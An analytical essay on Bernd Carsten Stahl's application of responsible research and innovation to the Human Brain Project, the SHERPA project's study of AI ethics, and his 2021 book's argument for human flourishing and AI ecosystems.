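# Bernd Carsten Stahl's Application of Responsible Research and Innovation to AI

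## Responsible research and innovation in the Human Brain Project

Bernd Carsten Stahl is Professor of Critical Research in Technology at the University of Nottingham and works on the ethics of computing. He was Ethics Director of the Human Brain Project, a ten-year European programme in neuroscience and computing, and coordinated SHERPA, an EU project on the ethics of AI and big data. He relied on responsible research and innovation (RRI) in both jobs and in a 2021 book on AI that draws on them. RRI is an approach to research governance that aligns research and its products with society's values, needs and expectations while the work is under way.

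René von Schomberg, a philosopher and former European Commission official, gave a much-cited definition of RRI as a transparent and interactive process in which innovators and the rest of society become responsive to each other, so that the results are ethically acceptable, sustainable and socially desirable. The Rome Declaration of November 2014, which Stahl quoted in his 2022 talk *Realising Ethics and Responsible Innovation in a Large Neuroinformatics Project*, describes it more plainly as continuously "aligning research and innovation to the values, needs and expectations of society". Both definitions go further than conventional research ethics, in which a committee asks whether a study may go ahead under the rules. RRI adds the question of what the research is for, and funders, policymakers and the public must share in answering it.

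European and British funders put responsible research and innovation into practice differently. The European Commission used six "keys": public engagement, open access, gender, ethics, science education and governance. These are topics, so an official can ask what a project has done about each. The AREA framework, which the UK's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council adapted from work by Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten, instead describes activities. Researchers anticipate where their work might lead, reflect on their purposes and assumptions, engage with people outside the laboratory, and act on what they learn. This process can uncover problems that are not on any list, but AREA offers no guidance on which problems to examine, a gap that troubled Stahl's team for years. The Human Brain Project did some work on all six keys, according to *From Responsible Research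 and Innovation to responsibility by design* (Stahl, Akintoye and colleagues, 2021), but it organised its ethics programme around AREA and for most of its life left open data, gender and science education largely to other parts of the project.

The Human Brain Project ran from 2013 to 2023. Its founder, the neuroscientist Henry Markram, had talked of simulating a human brain within ten years. The official aim was broader and was to build shared computing tools for brain research, medicine and brain-inspired technology. The work on brain-inspired technology connects the project to AI, since its engineers worked on chips whose circuits imitate neurons and on robots controlled by brain models. The project's main legacy is EBRAINS, a European research infrastructure that offers brain data, atlases, simulation software and access to supercomputers. According to the project's *Spotlights on major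 achievements* (2023), more than 500 researchers from 155 institutions in 19 countries took part.

Accounts of the Human Brain Project's funding differ, mostly because they count different things. The 2013 figure of a billion euros or more was a plan for total spending over ten years, including money from partners and national funders. The project never received that much. According to Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer*, it received €607 million from all sources, of which €406 million came from the EU in four phases. Stahl's slides give about €450 million from the Commission, a rounded figure from a year before the project ended. In Bitsch's anthology *Ethics and Society in Brain Research* (2023), von Schomberg still refers to a grant of slightly over €1 billion. The philosopher Kathinka Evers, who co-led the ethics programme, writes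 in the same anthology that social science and the humanities received about 5% of the budget. That would be about €30 million of the final total, and Stahl and his co-authors know of no single project that has invested more in RRI.

The ethics programme was part of a project that ran into trouble early. In July 2014 several hundred scientists signed an open letter to the Commission criticising the project's management and its narrow scientific focus. After mediation, the project separated scientific direction from management and brought back the cognitive neuroscience it had dropped. The Commission's reviewers also wanted firmer proof that every laboratory was obeying the rules, and ethics management grew from a small part of the programme into one of its main jobs.

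### How a concern moved through the project

In *Ethics Management and Responsible Research and Innovation in the Human Brain Project*, Rainey, Stahl and colleagues describe the project's ethics procedure as it stood around 2016. The ethics managers first sent every task in the project a questionnaire about animal experiments, human subjects and personal data, but also about more remote matters such as machine consciousness. If a laboratory answered that it worked on mice, the managers classified the answer, asked for the local authority's approval, and filed the approval in an ethics registry, an encrypted store whose index linked each approval to a task, a country and a task leader. The head of the laboratory remained accountable to the local authority.

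Every subproject also had an ethics rapporteur, usually a working scientist, who watched for problems among colleagues and reported them. In later years, rapporteurs did this through a one-page summary with annual updates. Reviewers from the Commission raised issues too, and any member of the public could do so through a web page called the Point of Registration of Ethical Issues. Rainey and colleagues report that submissions arrived but do not say how many or give an example.

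The Ethics Manager proposed new concerns for the "ethics map", and the programme's steering committee discussed them. The map plotted how likely an issue was to arise against how likely it was to affect society, which helped a small team decide where to spend its time. For recurring questions, the managers wrote standard operating procedures that applied across the project. For a problem that no rule covered, they drafted an action plan that defined the issue, listed the affected tasks and open questions, and set a timetable for review. They then met with the scientists concerned to agree on the plan.

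The Ethics Advisory Board, which was outside this chain, consisted of independent experts who advised the project's governing bodies and could raise issues on their own initiative. The Foresight Lab, a group of social scientists at King's College London, interviewed researchers and wrote short fictional scenarios about the near future to prompt debate in workshops. This work led to reports on future medicine, neuroscience, and computing and robotics. The Danish Board of Technology ran the public engagement, which reached more than 3,300 citizens in seven years, according to Stahl and colleagues.

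Stahl recalls in Bitsch's anthology that the team argued at length early on over a "laundry list" of expected ethical issues, then dropped it because it might have been endless. They made the ethics map instead. When he looked back at an early version seven or eight years later, he found every category still relevant. He said he would now argue for the list, because ethical issues change slowly and past ones are a good guide to future ones. That seems right for animal research and data protection, but his own example of a topic the team had missed is the ethics of AI, which his 2022 slides list as new since 2021. The Foresight Lab had published its report on computing and robotics in 2016, so people in the project had already been studying related technologies. A list drawn from experience would have worked well for most issues but missed the ethics of AI, which soon mattered a great deal.

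### Meta-responsibility

Staff kept asking who was responsible for ethics in the project. Rainey and colleagues report that the ethics managers answered "You are!", meaning that no scientist could hand the job to the ethics team. But if everyone is responsible, somebody has to keep track of who is doing what and notice what nobody is doing. They call this second job meta-responsibility, which means coordinating and shaping the responsibilities that people and bodies already have.

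Rainey and his colleagues draw their theory from two sources. They take six meanings of "responsibility", and allow that there may be more, from the philosopher Nicole Vincent: capacity, cause, role, outcome, virtue and liability. The distinctions are useful in practice. For example, a laboratory head has the role of obtaining an approval and is liable if it is missing, but may lack the capacity to judge whether an algorithm could guide a weapon. They take the idea of co-responsibility from Karl-Otto Apel, who holds that people share responsibility for what they do collectively and cannot pass it to an institution. They then make the bolder claim that responsibility lies in the quality of the project's discussions. Participants must ensure that the right people are included and that good questions are pursued. If a discussion fails, everyone who contributed shares the duty to put it right.

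The coordinating half of this is easy to defend because one can check that the registry existed and that each entry led to a person. The other half is weaker. Rainey and colleagues offer no test for telling a good discussion from a poor one, and they cast the ethics managers mainly as facilitators, who can do little if scientists listen politely and carry on as before. When a duty falls on all contributors, each can leave it to the rest, which is what Apel worried about.

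Evidence on how well the coordination worked is mixed. Three members of the first advisory bodies, Berit Bringedal, Markus Christen and Josep Domingo-Ferrer, write in Bitsch's anthology that their board never had an overall view of the personal data the project's teams were collecting or where it went. They count the channels for sharing information and raising concerns as a success. But the unpaid volunteers could not keep up with everything sensitive in a project of this size. In the end they dealt with the higher-level questions that coordinators and team leaders sent them, and the board lost a good part of its independence by relying on managers in this way.

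### Data governance, from concern to rule

Data protection is the best-documented case of a concern passing through the whole system. The project's medical researchers wanted to search hospital records for "signatures" of brain disease. In the first years, the Foresight Lab brought them together with outside experts and stakeholders, and it emerged that patients might never have given consent broad enough for this use. People were generally willing to let medical researchers use their data, but less willing if the benefits would go to private owners.

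Data protection became urgent as the project prepared to open its computing platforms in March 2016. The Ethics Manager prompted the creation of a data protection working group, whose main product, according to Rainey and colleagues, was a set of terms and conditions for the Collaboratory, the project's central online workspace. The ethics programme and the advisory board also wrote a public Opinion on data protection and privacy, the first of three such documents. The later two dealt with dual use and AI. The project then created the post of data protection officer. Damian Eke of De Montfort University reports in the anthology that by 2023 EBRAINS had committees to review data access, a gateway for human data, and technical measures such as encryption and pseudonymisation.

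So a concern led to rules that bind the users of a scientific platform. It is harder to tell how much RRI contributed, because the EU adopted its General Data Protection Regulation in 2016 and applied it from 2018. Stahl and colleagues say the regulation focused attention across the project and made it possible to pay for a data protection officer. A project with no interest in RRI would have had to take many of the same steps. The ethics programme more plausibly explains why the work started early and involved a wider discussion.

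The later public engagement shows that the outcome was much less certain when no law backed a request. In 2021 and 2022 the Danish Board of Technology consulted more than 450 citizens in six countries about brain data. The citizens asked for an independent European board to oversee the collection and sharing of data. The organisers' essay in the anthology describes the board only as one possible solution among others.

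Dual use is the opposite case, since EU rules required only that the project's work be for civil purposes. The ethics programme argued in a 2018 Opinion that the division between civil and military was too crude, and that researchers should also consider political, security and intelligence uses of their work. The project's directors responded by setting up a permanent working group, made up mostly of ethics rapporteurs, which met every two months and trained young researchers. The recommendation changed the project's organisation without legal pressure, but it is unclear whether it changed anyone's research. Inga Ulnicane, describing the group in the anthology, mentions awareness, a shared vocabulary and a safe place to raise worries, but no team that altered its plans.

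### What the programme changed, and what its members found hard

Neither Stahl and colleagues nor the contributors to the anthology name an experiment that scientists stopped or redesigned on the ethics programme's advice. There may be unpublished cases, since many action plans came out of private meetings.

The clearest reported effect on the science began with a workshop that the Foresight Lab held in Switzerland in June 2015. It brought together brain modellers from inside and outside the project, when many outsiders distrusted it. The lab's members, Christine Aicardi, Michael Reinsborough, Nikolas Rose and two colleagues, write in Bitsch's anthology that the workshop opened a conversation with the makers of The Virtual Brain, a rival simulation platform that later joined the project and became a key part of it. This is their own account, with no independent check. If it is accurate, social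 scientists changed what the project built by helping competing laboratories trust each other, without anyone having raised an ethical objection.

The share of women among the project's scientists in leading positions rose from 16% in September 2017 to 36% in January 2022. Karin Grasenick and Pilar Flores Romero, who worked on the project's equality measures, take this as proof of success. But they do not compare the rise with figures from similar projects over the same years, and the RRI team became responsible for gender only in the last phase. The Commission's ethics reviewers, who had found the project's early efforts unsatisfactory, gave it their top rating of "excellent" for the first time in May 2022. The rating is good evidence that compliance improved, but RRI involves more than compliance.

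Compliance work kept displacing the team's other work, because a missing animal permit is plainly urgent and questions about the distant uses of a brain model can be postponed. Stahl and colleagues list this among their main lessons. They also report that some scientists saw time spent on social questions as a distraction, and that some disputed the team's right to make recommendations to the project or to publish them. The team could not agree on what RRI was, even while writing the 2021 article. Its performance indicators counted papers, workshops and reviewed approvals, and Stahl and colleagues doubt the value of such numbers. These problems are hard to reconcile with the earlier statement by Rainey and colleagues that a well-disposed attitude had "overwhelmingly" replaced frustration with ethics as a box-ticking exercise. Rainey and colleagues cite no survey for this, and the later, less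 positive account is more believable.

Timing was a further obstacle. The Foresight Lab's members conclude that people in their position need to be involved early and have an accepted role with the governing bodies, but they mostly had neither. For example, the brain simulation work continued Markram's Blue Brain Project, which had started in 2005, eight years before anyone in the Human Brain Project could anticipate or reflect on where it might lead. Many researchers also saw their work as basic science, far from any harmful use. The lab's members claim to have raised awareness among some of them, and say that more is needed to make RRI last.

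Bringedal, Christen and Domingo-Ferrer raise two governance problems that recall the complaints of 2014. A project that has cost this much becomes too big to fail, and people who compete for large grants learn to oversell. The advisory board found no effective way to deal with either problem. The three suspect that ethics programmes, including their own committees, are also tempted to oversell.

Von Schomberg's criticism in the same volume is the most searching, partly because he is sympathetic to the project. He grants that it made its research more responsible, but says that the innovation part of "responsible research and innovation" was missing. As he reads it, the project's technology-transfer office worked on the old assumption that anything with commercial potential deserves encouragement. He fears a rush of brain-stimulation devices that rely on private algorithms and that regulators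 cannot inspect, and he proposes a code of conduct for companies that use the project's data. Stahl and colleagues had announced work on commercialisation for the final phase, and the AI Opinion of 2021 led to interviews, a survey of the project's AI researchers and a workshop on the subject. These produced recommendations, but not the requirements for companies that von Schomberg was asking for.

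### Responsibility by design

By 2020 the team faced the problem that project funding would end in 2023 while EBRAINS would continue. Stahl and colleagues proposed responsibility by design, which means building RRI into the lasting structures of a research programme so that it survives the end of project funding. They moved some ethics staff from their separate unit into the scientific and technical teams, began to form a community of users who would help set the infrastructure's priorities, and prepared training for people who would arrive after the ethics team had gone.

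Responsibility by design was also meant to shape the decision whether to launch a programme at all, as well as funding policy and the way universities and companies organise themselves. Its proponents admit that RRI usually arrives after the main decisions, when it can do little more than adjust a project at the margins and lend it legitimacy. This is a fair diagnosis of what went wrong in the Human Brain Project. But by the time they could try a remedy, EBRAINS was already the project's chosen legacy, and the open question was how to run it. The wider ambition points towards Stahl's later work on innovation ecosystems, and nothing done in EBRAINS tests it.

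The narrower version had produced some results by the spring of 2023. According to Bitsch's anthology, EBRAINS had taken over the compliance process, and its board had adopted an Ethics and Society Vision. A standing Ethics and Society Committee to advise on carrying out that vision existed in outline. *Building a responsible innovation toolkit as project legacy* describes a toolkit meant to pass ten years of practice on to EBRAINS. Stahl and colleagues had expected that, with EBRAINS dependent on core funding from member states, legal requirements would survive more easily than foresight or public engagement. They also saw that the effects would show only after the people paid to study them had left.

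George Ogoh, who ran the training programme, had 17 modules ready for future users, but nobody was funded to teach them. He doubted that busy scientists would find the material on their own, let alone work through it, and recommended that EBRAINS find a suitable way to "compel them to engage" with it.

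## How the SHERPA project studied the ethics of AI

The Human Brain Project took up the ethics of AI late, when Stahl was already running SHERPA ("Shaping the ethical dimensions of smart information systems"), which lasted from 2018 to 2021. CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, lists 11 partners from six European countries. They included universities, the Finnish security company F-Secure, the Dutch standards institute and a Belgian artist. The EU contributed €2.8 million, according to De Montfort University's *DMU to lead Europe-wide computer ethics project*.

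The SHERPA project used the term "smart information system" for a system that combines AI with big data analytics. The pairing made sense because machine learning usually needs large data sets, so worries about AI often involve data as well. The term never caught on, and Stahl and his co-authors later went back to writing "AI".

The EU funded SHERPA from a part of its budget meant for developing responsible research and innovation (RRI). In a 2018 article, *Ethics and Privacy in AI and Big Data*, Stahl and David Wright of Trilateral Research, another SHERPA partner, had proposed RRI as the way to deal with these technologies. SHERPA's work plan resembles the AREA framework. The team wrote five scenarios to anticipate future uses of AI, consulted people outside the project through interviews, surveys and a stakeholder board, and turned the results into guidelines and policy advice. Unlike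 the ethics team in the Human Brain Project, which had worked alongside the scientists it hoped to influence, SHERPA's researchers studied systems that other organisations had built or bought. They could change those systems only by persuading developers to follow guidelines or the EU to make rules.

### Ten case studies

The team started with organisations already using AI in ten fields, including insurance, agriculture, retail, government and the monitoring of employees. In each case they aimed to interview at least one technical expert who understood the system and one person with managerial knowledge. They interviewed 42 people in total, or about four per case, according to Stahl's *Artificial Intelligence for a Better Future*. The researchers then reviewed one another's draft reports to keep the cases comparable.

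In *Organisational responses to the ethical issues of artificial intelligence*, Stahl, Antoniou and colleagues (2021) found that the organisations knew the debate about AI ethics well and were keen to deal with problems early. Their responses fell into five groups: internal reflection, technical fixes, human oversight, staff training, and weighing one good against another. These responses were only a small part of what the academic literature recommends.

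The finding about awareness needs some caution, because organisations that let ethicists interview their staff are probably more alert to ethics than most, and employees have reasons to present their employer well. The project also planned to interview members of the organisation, not the customers it insured or the citizens it served.

### Forty-one answers

The second source was a Delphi study, a survey of experts in several rounds. The first round opened in October 2019 and had five open questions, starting with one about the three most important ethical or human rights issues raised by AI or big data. According to Stahl's book, 250 experts received the survey, 93 engaged with it and 41 gave usable answers. *Delphi Study Report* (Santiago, Stahl and colleagues, 2020) gives the first two figures as 231 and 100. On either count, fewer than one in five of those invited gave usable answers.

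The plan was to include about 60 experts, but only 26 gave usable answers in the second round and 43 in the third, despite reminders, personal messages and the offer of a €10 voucher, which nobody claimed. Santiago and colleagues suggest that the questionnaire was too long, that the pandemic left experts short of time, and that many were tired of being asked about AI. The project's separate online survey also fell short. SHERPA's slides from March 2020 mention more than 1,000 respondents, but its *How can we ensure that AI is ethical and supports human rights?* reports only "more than 300".

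A low response need not ruin a Delphi study, because the method collects points from well-informed people rather than estimating what share of all experts hold a view. *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), a more recent study of European AI governance, used only 29 experts, but its aim was to find where experts disagreed, and a small panel can reveal a disagreement.

SHERPA's first round similarly shows only that lack of transparency (19 mentions), lack of privacy (17) and bias (17) were on the minds of people who work on AI ethics, mostly in Europe. Forty-one answers cannot show that these issues matter most or that the list is complete. No respondent mentioned the environment or the workers who mine the materials and assemble the devices, and only one mentioned physical injury from self-driving cars or weapons. The researchers added the environment and supply chains before the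 second round, drawing on SHERPA's other work.

### The list of 39 issues

The team combined the case studies with the first-round answers and identified 39 ethical issues, which Stahl later sorted into three groups in his book. The issues range from misuse of personal data and the disappearance of jobs to the "awakening" of AI, meaning machine consciousness or superintelligence. The team included an issue if respondents saw it as a problem, and did not use an ethical theory to decide whether they were right. This let people outside philosophy set the agenda, but the list therefore records what people worry about, and someone still has to argue that each worry is justified.

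Stahl writes that the researchers merged similar issues in group discussions and gave each a name and a short definition. He gives no rule for deciding when two issues are the same, which is probably why near-duplicates remained. The clearest example is "power asymmetries" and "unequal power relations". They had identical definitions in the second-round questionnaire, covering people's ability to take part in debate and the few corporations powerful enough to "act above the law". "Lack of quality data" and "accuracy of data" also overlap heavily.

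The duplicate was an accidental test of how much an issue's label affected its rating. In the second round, about 25 people scored each issue from 1 to 5 for reach (how many people it affects), significance (how much it affects them) and attention (how likely it is to provoke public debate). When the team averaged the three scores, power asymmetries came eleventh with 3.67, and power relations, which had the same definition, came sixteenth with 3.53.

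Misuse of personal data ranked first, scoring 4.05 on a five-point scale, followed by lack of privacy (3.96), poor access to trustworthy information (3.85), and bias and impact on democracy (both 3.80). In *Exploring ethics and human rights in artificial intelligence*, Stahl, Brooks and colleagues (2023) accept that many differences are too small to support an exact order. They report confidence intervals of 0.14 to 0.2 points, which seem too narrow. With 25 raters, most individual scores would have to lie within about half a point of the average to produce such intervals, and that is unusual on a five-point scale.

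The broad pattern is safer to rely on. Concerns about personal data ranked near the top, and the awakening of AI ranked near the bottom, with a score of 3.01, although respondents thought it attracted a lot of attention. They answered in spring 2020, before ChatGPT, and a panel today might well answer differently.

### How regulation dropped out

The second-round panel also rated 52 possible remedies. Regulation had been the most common suggestion in the first round, but none of the 18 regulatory measures ranked in the top 15, and 12 ranked in the bottom 15.

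Much of this reversal comes from the scoring. Respondents rated each remedy for desirability, feasibility and probability, and the team again averaged the three. Better enforcement of human rights law scored 4.29 for desirability but only 2.71 for probability, which lowered its average to 3.44. Ethical codes of conduct ranked 22nd for desirability among the 26 measures that were neither regulatory nor technical, but they already existed, so they scored well on probability and reached the final round with an average of 4.11. In effect, the formula favoured remedies that were likely to happen anyway. It does not explain the whole reversal, since regulatory measures also had the lowest average desirability, at 3.70 against 4.34 for technical ones.

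In the third round, 43 people each chose up to three of the top 15 remedies for immediate action. No regulatory measures were left on this list. Methods for systematically testing AI systems received 16 votes, frameworks and toolkits for managing projects 13, and dialogue with stakeholders 10.

Stahl and his co-authors had hoped to find a consensus but did not. In their 2023 article, they conclude that the debate is badly framed. They argue that AI is too broad a category and its problems are too interconnected for anyone to match each issue with a remedy, so it would be better to think about whole systems or ecosystems.

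The study's design could more simply explain why the panel failed to agree. A Delphi study normally moves people towards agreement by showing them the group's answers and then asking the same question again. SHERPA sent its panel a summary after each of the first two rounds but asked something different each time, so nobody was asked to reconsider a rating. At least 17 of the third-round respondents had not given a usable answer in the second round, and because the survey was anonymous, the team could not tell who they were. The panel's disagreement is therefore weak evidence for the ecosystem view, which may still be right for other reasons.

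### Turning a principle into a task

SHERPA published two sets of guidelines, one for developing AI and big data systems and one for using them. *Guidelines for the development and the use of SIS* (Lundgren, Brey and colleagues, 2019) calls them "operational", meaning ready for use. The developers' set follows CRISP-DM, a common model of the stages of a data project: understanding the purpose, preparing data, building a model, evaluation and deployment. It attaches ethical tasks to these stages, a method called "ethics by design" in the subtitle of *Guidelines for the Ethical Development of AI and Big Data Systems* (Brey, Lundgren and colleagues).

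For example, telling a team that AI should be unbiased doesn't tell them what to do. SHERPA's *Guidelines for Ethical Development and Use of SIS* sets a specific task for the deployment and implementation phase: make sure other people have a way to flag harmful bias. Suppose a company is about to release software that ranks job applicants. It might set up a contact point for recruiters and rejected applicants and name someone to handle their reports, and an outsider can check whether it has done so.

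Ethics by design is based on the idea that engineers do better with concrete tasks than with philosophical questions, which few of them are trained to answer. The method doesn't specify how to carry out each task, because that depends on the product and the organisation. Very different companies can therefore use it, but a company could also set up an address for complaints, mark the task as done and never read the messages.

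### What became of the proposals

Bhalla and Stahl set out nine recommendations in early 2021. The one on ethics by design has the clearest result. SHERPA had asked the European Commission to promote ethics by design in EU-funded research, and SHERPA's *Shaping the Ethical Dimensions of Smart Information Systems* states that AI research funded by Horizon Europe, the EU research programme that began in 2021, must comply with ethics-by-design principles. The EU's ethics reviewers took a course on the approach. The requirement does not apply to companies that take no EU research money. SHERPA also ended in 2021, too early for its members to see whether funded teams built anything differently.

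SIENNA, an EU project on the ethics of AI and robotics, human enhancement and genomics, deserves at least as much credit as SHERPA for the Commission's adoption of ethics by design. The two projects set out in 2019 to develop a complete version of the method together, with the Commission's approval, according to Brey and Dainow. Philip Brey, a philosopher at the University of Twente, led SIENNA and was also a main author of SHERPA's guidelines. SHERPA's guidelines for users leave further implementation documents to SIENNA, and SIENNA (2021) had its own plan for winning over EU institutions. A third project, PANELFIT, worked on legal and ethical guidelines for computing research. The EU spent €10 million on the three, according to The Ethics Blog at Uppsala University. The projects did influence the Commission, but it already wanted the method and had paid for it and approved it in advance.

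The case for influence on legislation is much weaker. SHERPA recommended a mandatory EU framework for AI and an independent EU agency, although its panel had given regulatory measures the lowest scores. Santiago and colleagues explain that they relied on the project's other research, and that the panel had favoured soft measures because these were cheap, quick and easy. Given the flaws in the scoring, they were probably right to overrule the panel. Still, setting aside stakeholders' priorities after asking for them is awkward for a project built on responsible research and innovation.

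The timing also makes a large role for SHERPA less likely. The Commission announced its plan to regulate AI in a White Paper in February 2020, before the Delphi panel had rated any laws. SHERPA, SIENNA and PANELFIT planned their final event with the European Parliament's technology panel for 23 March 2021, and the Commission published its proposal for the AI Act four weeks later. SHERPA commented on an earlier Parliament report on AI ethics, but it was one of many groups asking for a law that the Commission already planned.

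The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and its first bans applied from February 2025. Its duties for high-risk systems, which come closest to what the SHERPA researchers wanted, do not apply yet. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, as The National Law Review reported in July 2026 in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

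SHERPA drafted terms of reference for the independent agency, but it was never created. The EU set up an AI Office inside the Commission and left much of the enforcement to national authorities. SHERPA also wanted a common baseline for AI impact assessments. The Act's requirement is narrower. Public bodies and certain companies, such as banks that score people's credit, must assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before using it. That duty is among those postponed. The Act does not require anyone to appoint an AI ethics officer, which was another of the nine recommendations.

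Bhalla and Stahl report that the SHERPA project contributed to a standard for health and wellness apps, which includes an annex on ethics.

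## The 2021 book's argument about human flourishing and AI ecosystems

SHERPA produced a list of 39 ethical issues and dozens of possible remedies, but no consensus on which mattered most. In his 2021 book, Stahl sorts the issues by what people mean by "AI", proposes human flourishing as the aim by which to judge them, and describes AI as a set of ecosystems that governments and organisations can steer towards that aim.

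### Three meanings of AI

Machine learning is Stahl's main example of narrow AI, a technique that reproduces one specific mental ability. It needs a lot of data, and even experts cannot fully explain or predict its outputs. General AI would match human intelligence as a whole, so it raises questions about what intelligence is and what makes people human. Stahl describes many products called AI as converging socio-technical systems, which combine AI with other technologies and the people and institutions that use them. These systems can shape people's choices without anyone noticing, and their effects are hard to trace to any one person's decision.

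The distinction is useful for understanding problems with, for example, a program that screens CVs. If the program has learned from past hiring decisions to prefer men, the problem comes from the machine learning. But a more accurate model would not help if most employers use such programs and rejected applicants have nobody to appeal to, because that problem comes from how society has organised hiring.

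Stahl matches each meaning of AI to a group of ethical issues. The last column shows how many of SHERPA's 39 issues he puts in each group.

| Meaning of AI | Group of issues | Examples | SHERPA issues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | Issues arising from machine learning | Privacy, reliability, transparency, bias | 12 |
| Converging socio-technical systems | Living in a digital world | Lost jobs, concentrated power, loss of freedom | 26 |
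| General AI | Metaphysical issues | Machine consciousness, superintelligence | 1 |

The only metaphysical issue from SHERPA's list is the "awakening" of AI. Stahl added the other five, including superintelligence and changes to human nature, so the third group is based more on his definitions than on what SHERPA's respondents said. The boundary between the two larger groups is also unclear, since bias is in one and unfairness in the other. He calls the matching a heuristic, and it works well enough for navigating a long list.

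### Flourishing as the aim

To work out how to respond to concerns about AI, Stahl turns to Aristotle's idea of the good life, which the philosopher Terry Bynum had adapted to computing as "flourishing ethics". Bynum holds that people flourish by doing what they are especially equipped to do, and that this requires living in society, having knowledge, and being able to think about their goals and choose wisely. Because talents differ, there are many ways to flourish. Stahl likes that this approach leaves room for other ethical theories, since someone who cares about flourishing can still weigh consequences and respect duties.

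Stahl then separates three purposes for building AI: efficiency and profit, social control, and human flourishing. These can overlap. A rich economy can afford to switch to solar power, and a government campaign that nudges people to get a flu jab is a mild form of social control that may keep them healthy. The overlap is realistic, but it means a company seeking profit can nearly always claim to promote flourishing too. Stahl himself asks who would admit to wanting the opposite. We therefore learn little from a stated purpose unless we can check whether people are flourishing.

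The book draws on three bodies of thought to help with this. Critical theory, rooted in Marx, examines what holds people back, such as the way employers organise work. The capability approach of Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum focuses on what people are actually able to do and be, and has inspired measures such as the United Nations' Human Development Index. Responsible research and innovation (RRI) adds a process that funders and policymakers already know.

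Stahl connects RRI to human flourishing through von Schomberg's definition, which calls for socially desirable results. He reads this as implying that the results should help people flourish. This inference is loose, because societies have often desired things that made many of their members' lives worse. But the connection gives RRI a new role in his work. In the Human Brain Project, RRI was the framework for the whole ethics programme, whereas in the book it is one way of promoting flourishing, a goal that comes from outside RRI.

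### Flourishing against lists of principles

Most guidelines on AI ethics are lists of principles. A 2019 review by Anna Jobin and colleagues found 11 common ones, including transparency, privacy and fairness. Stahl traces this approach to medical ethics and thinks it suits AI badly. Medical research usually aims at better health, so medical ethicists can take the goal for granted and ask only whether researchers pursue it properly. Nobody can assume that an AI project has a good goal. A camera that reads pupils' emotions in class might be accurate and secure without helping the pupils, so asking what a system is for is an improvement on working through a list of principles.

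Stahl also complains that the principles conflict and that the lists do not rank them. For example, transparency may require a company to reveal data that privacy requires it to hide. He says flourishing offers a point of comparison that can help with such conflicts.

This is less convincing, as Stahl's own example shows. He suggests that apps for tracing COVID-19 infections might promote flourishing by saving lives. But in *AI Ecosystems for Human Flourishing* (2021), the book's chapter of recommendations, he uses the same apps to show how people come into conflict while pursuing flourishing. Privacy campaigners and public health experts could both say they were defending it, since privacy and health are both part of a good life. Nussbaum's list of ten capabilities doesn't solve this problem, because it includes both bodily health and control over one's environment, and someone still has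 to decide which matters more when they clash.

A shared aim helps in easier cases. Suppose a hospital must choose between publishing the data behind a diagnostic tool and protecting its patients' records. If it asks what patients would gain from each, it may find that a good summary of the data gives them most of what they need. Asking this is much less useful when one group gains and another loses, which is common with AI.

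Stahl recommends flourishing partly because it works "without presupposing substantive moral positions". Almost anyone can therefore accept it, but for the same reason it cannot resolve disagreements between people whose moral positions differ. He accepts that how to flourish will always be an open question and wants stakeholders to debate it. In practice, then, stakeholders would settle the hard cases through the kind of debate that RRI calls for, using flourishing as a reminder of what they are trying to achieve.

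### From Moore's ecosystems to three requirements

The business writer James Moore applied the biological idea of an ecosystem to companies in 1993. IBM, for example, was part of an ecosystem of firms that grew up around the personal computer. These firms depended on one another, both competed and cooperated, and changed together. IBM led the ecosystem for a while and then lost its lead. Other researchers extended the idea to innovation ecosystems, and policymakers adopted it too. In its 2020 White Paper on AI, the European Commission promised an "ecosystem of excellence" and an "ecosystem of trust".

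Stahl uses the ecosystem metaphor because he sees AI's problems as too interconnected to tackle one by one, a conclusion he also drew from the Delphi study. For instance, a strict liability rule meant to protect patients might drive small firms out of business and leave hospitals dependent on one large supplier.

From this picture he derives three requirements for anyone who wants to change an AI ecosystem:

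- **A clear boundary.** They must say which places, technologies and aims they have in mind. The Commission often failed to do this. Its White Paper was about AI, a related report added robotics and the internet of things, and a third document used the term "deep tech", which included blockchain and supercomputing.
- **A maintained base of knowledge.** Members of the ecosystem need to understand the technology, the ethical issues and the procedures for dealing with them. RRI comes in again here, because these procedures include anticipating the future and engaging with outsiders. People also need the skills to use what they know.
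- **Adaptive governance.** Rules should be easy to revise, since nobody can predict all their effects. They should also build on responsibilities that people already have, which is the idea of meta-responsibility from the Human Brain Project.

This advice is sensible, but it hardly depends on the idea of an ecosystem, since anyone regulating a fast-moving industry should define what they are regulating, understand it and be ready to adapt. The requirements can also conflict, because a boundary clear enough for a law may be in the wrong place two years later. Stahl calls them necessary but very unlikely to be sufficient.

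His recommendations cover six areas. He wants policymakers and others to:

- say which technology they mean, and use the term "AI" sparingly;
- treat ethics as part of scientific excellence, so that funders judge the two together;
- develop measures of flourishing, starting from the Human Development Index, the UN's Sustainable Development Goals and human rights;
- share knowledge of AI's benefits and risks, for example through simple labels on products;
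- give stakeholders a regular say in decisions;
- make some organisation responsible for coordinating all this.

Stahl's call for clear boundaries is hard to reconcile with the term he prefers for broad debates, "emerging digital technologies", which covers everything from narrow AI to quantum computing and is even harder to define than "AI". Measuring flourishing matters most for his argument, because without it nobody can tell whether a change has helped. He admits that no agreed method exists and that a complete measure is very unlikely. Economists who tried to measure Nussbaum's capabilities could capture some obstacles to flourishing but not all of them.

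### A small company in a responsible ecosystem

The book left open what a well-run ecosystem would look like to its members. Stahl (2022) takes up this question in *Responsible innovation ecosystems*, starting from a gap in the research. In July 2021 he searched Scopus, a database of academic publications, and found 1,258 with "innovation ecosystem" in the title, abstract or keywords. Only nine of these also contained "ethic".

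A word search is a crude test, as Stahl more or less admits. It misses papers that discuss sustainability or democracy without mentioning ethics, and three of the five highly cited papers he examined more closely do discuss such topics. The five papers better support his narrower claim that researchers offer little guidance on how to build ethical concerns into an ecosystem, though five is a small sample.

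Stahl fills the gap with the AREA framework. A responsible innovation ecosystem should aim at socially desirable results and help its members anticipate, reflect, engage and act. Acting may include changing the ecosystem itself. This is a big step from the Human Brain Project, where everyone belonged to one project and the ethics team could call a meeting, because nobody employs all the members of an ecosystem or can require them to attend.

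Stahl illustrates the idea with a small company in an AI ecosystem. He doesn't say what the company makes, but it could, for example, sell European employers software that ranks job applicants.

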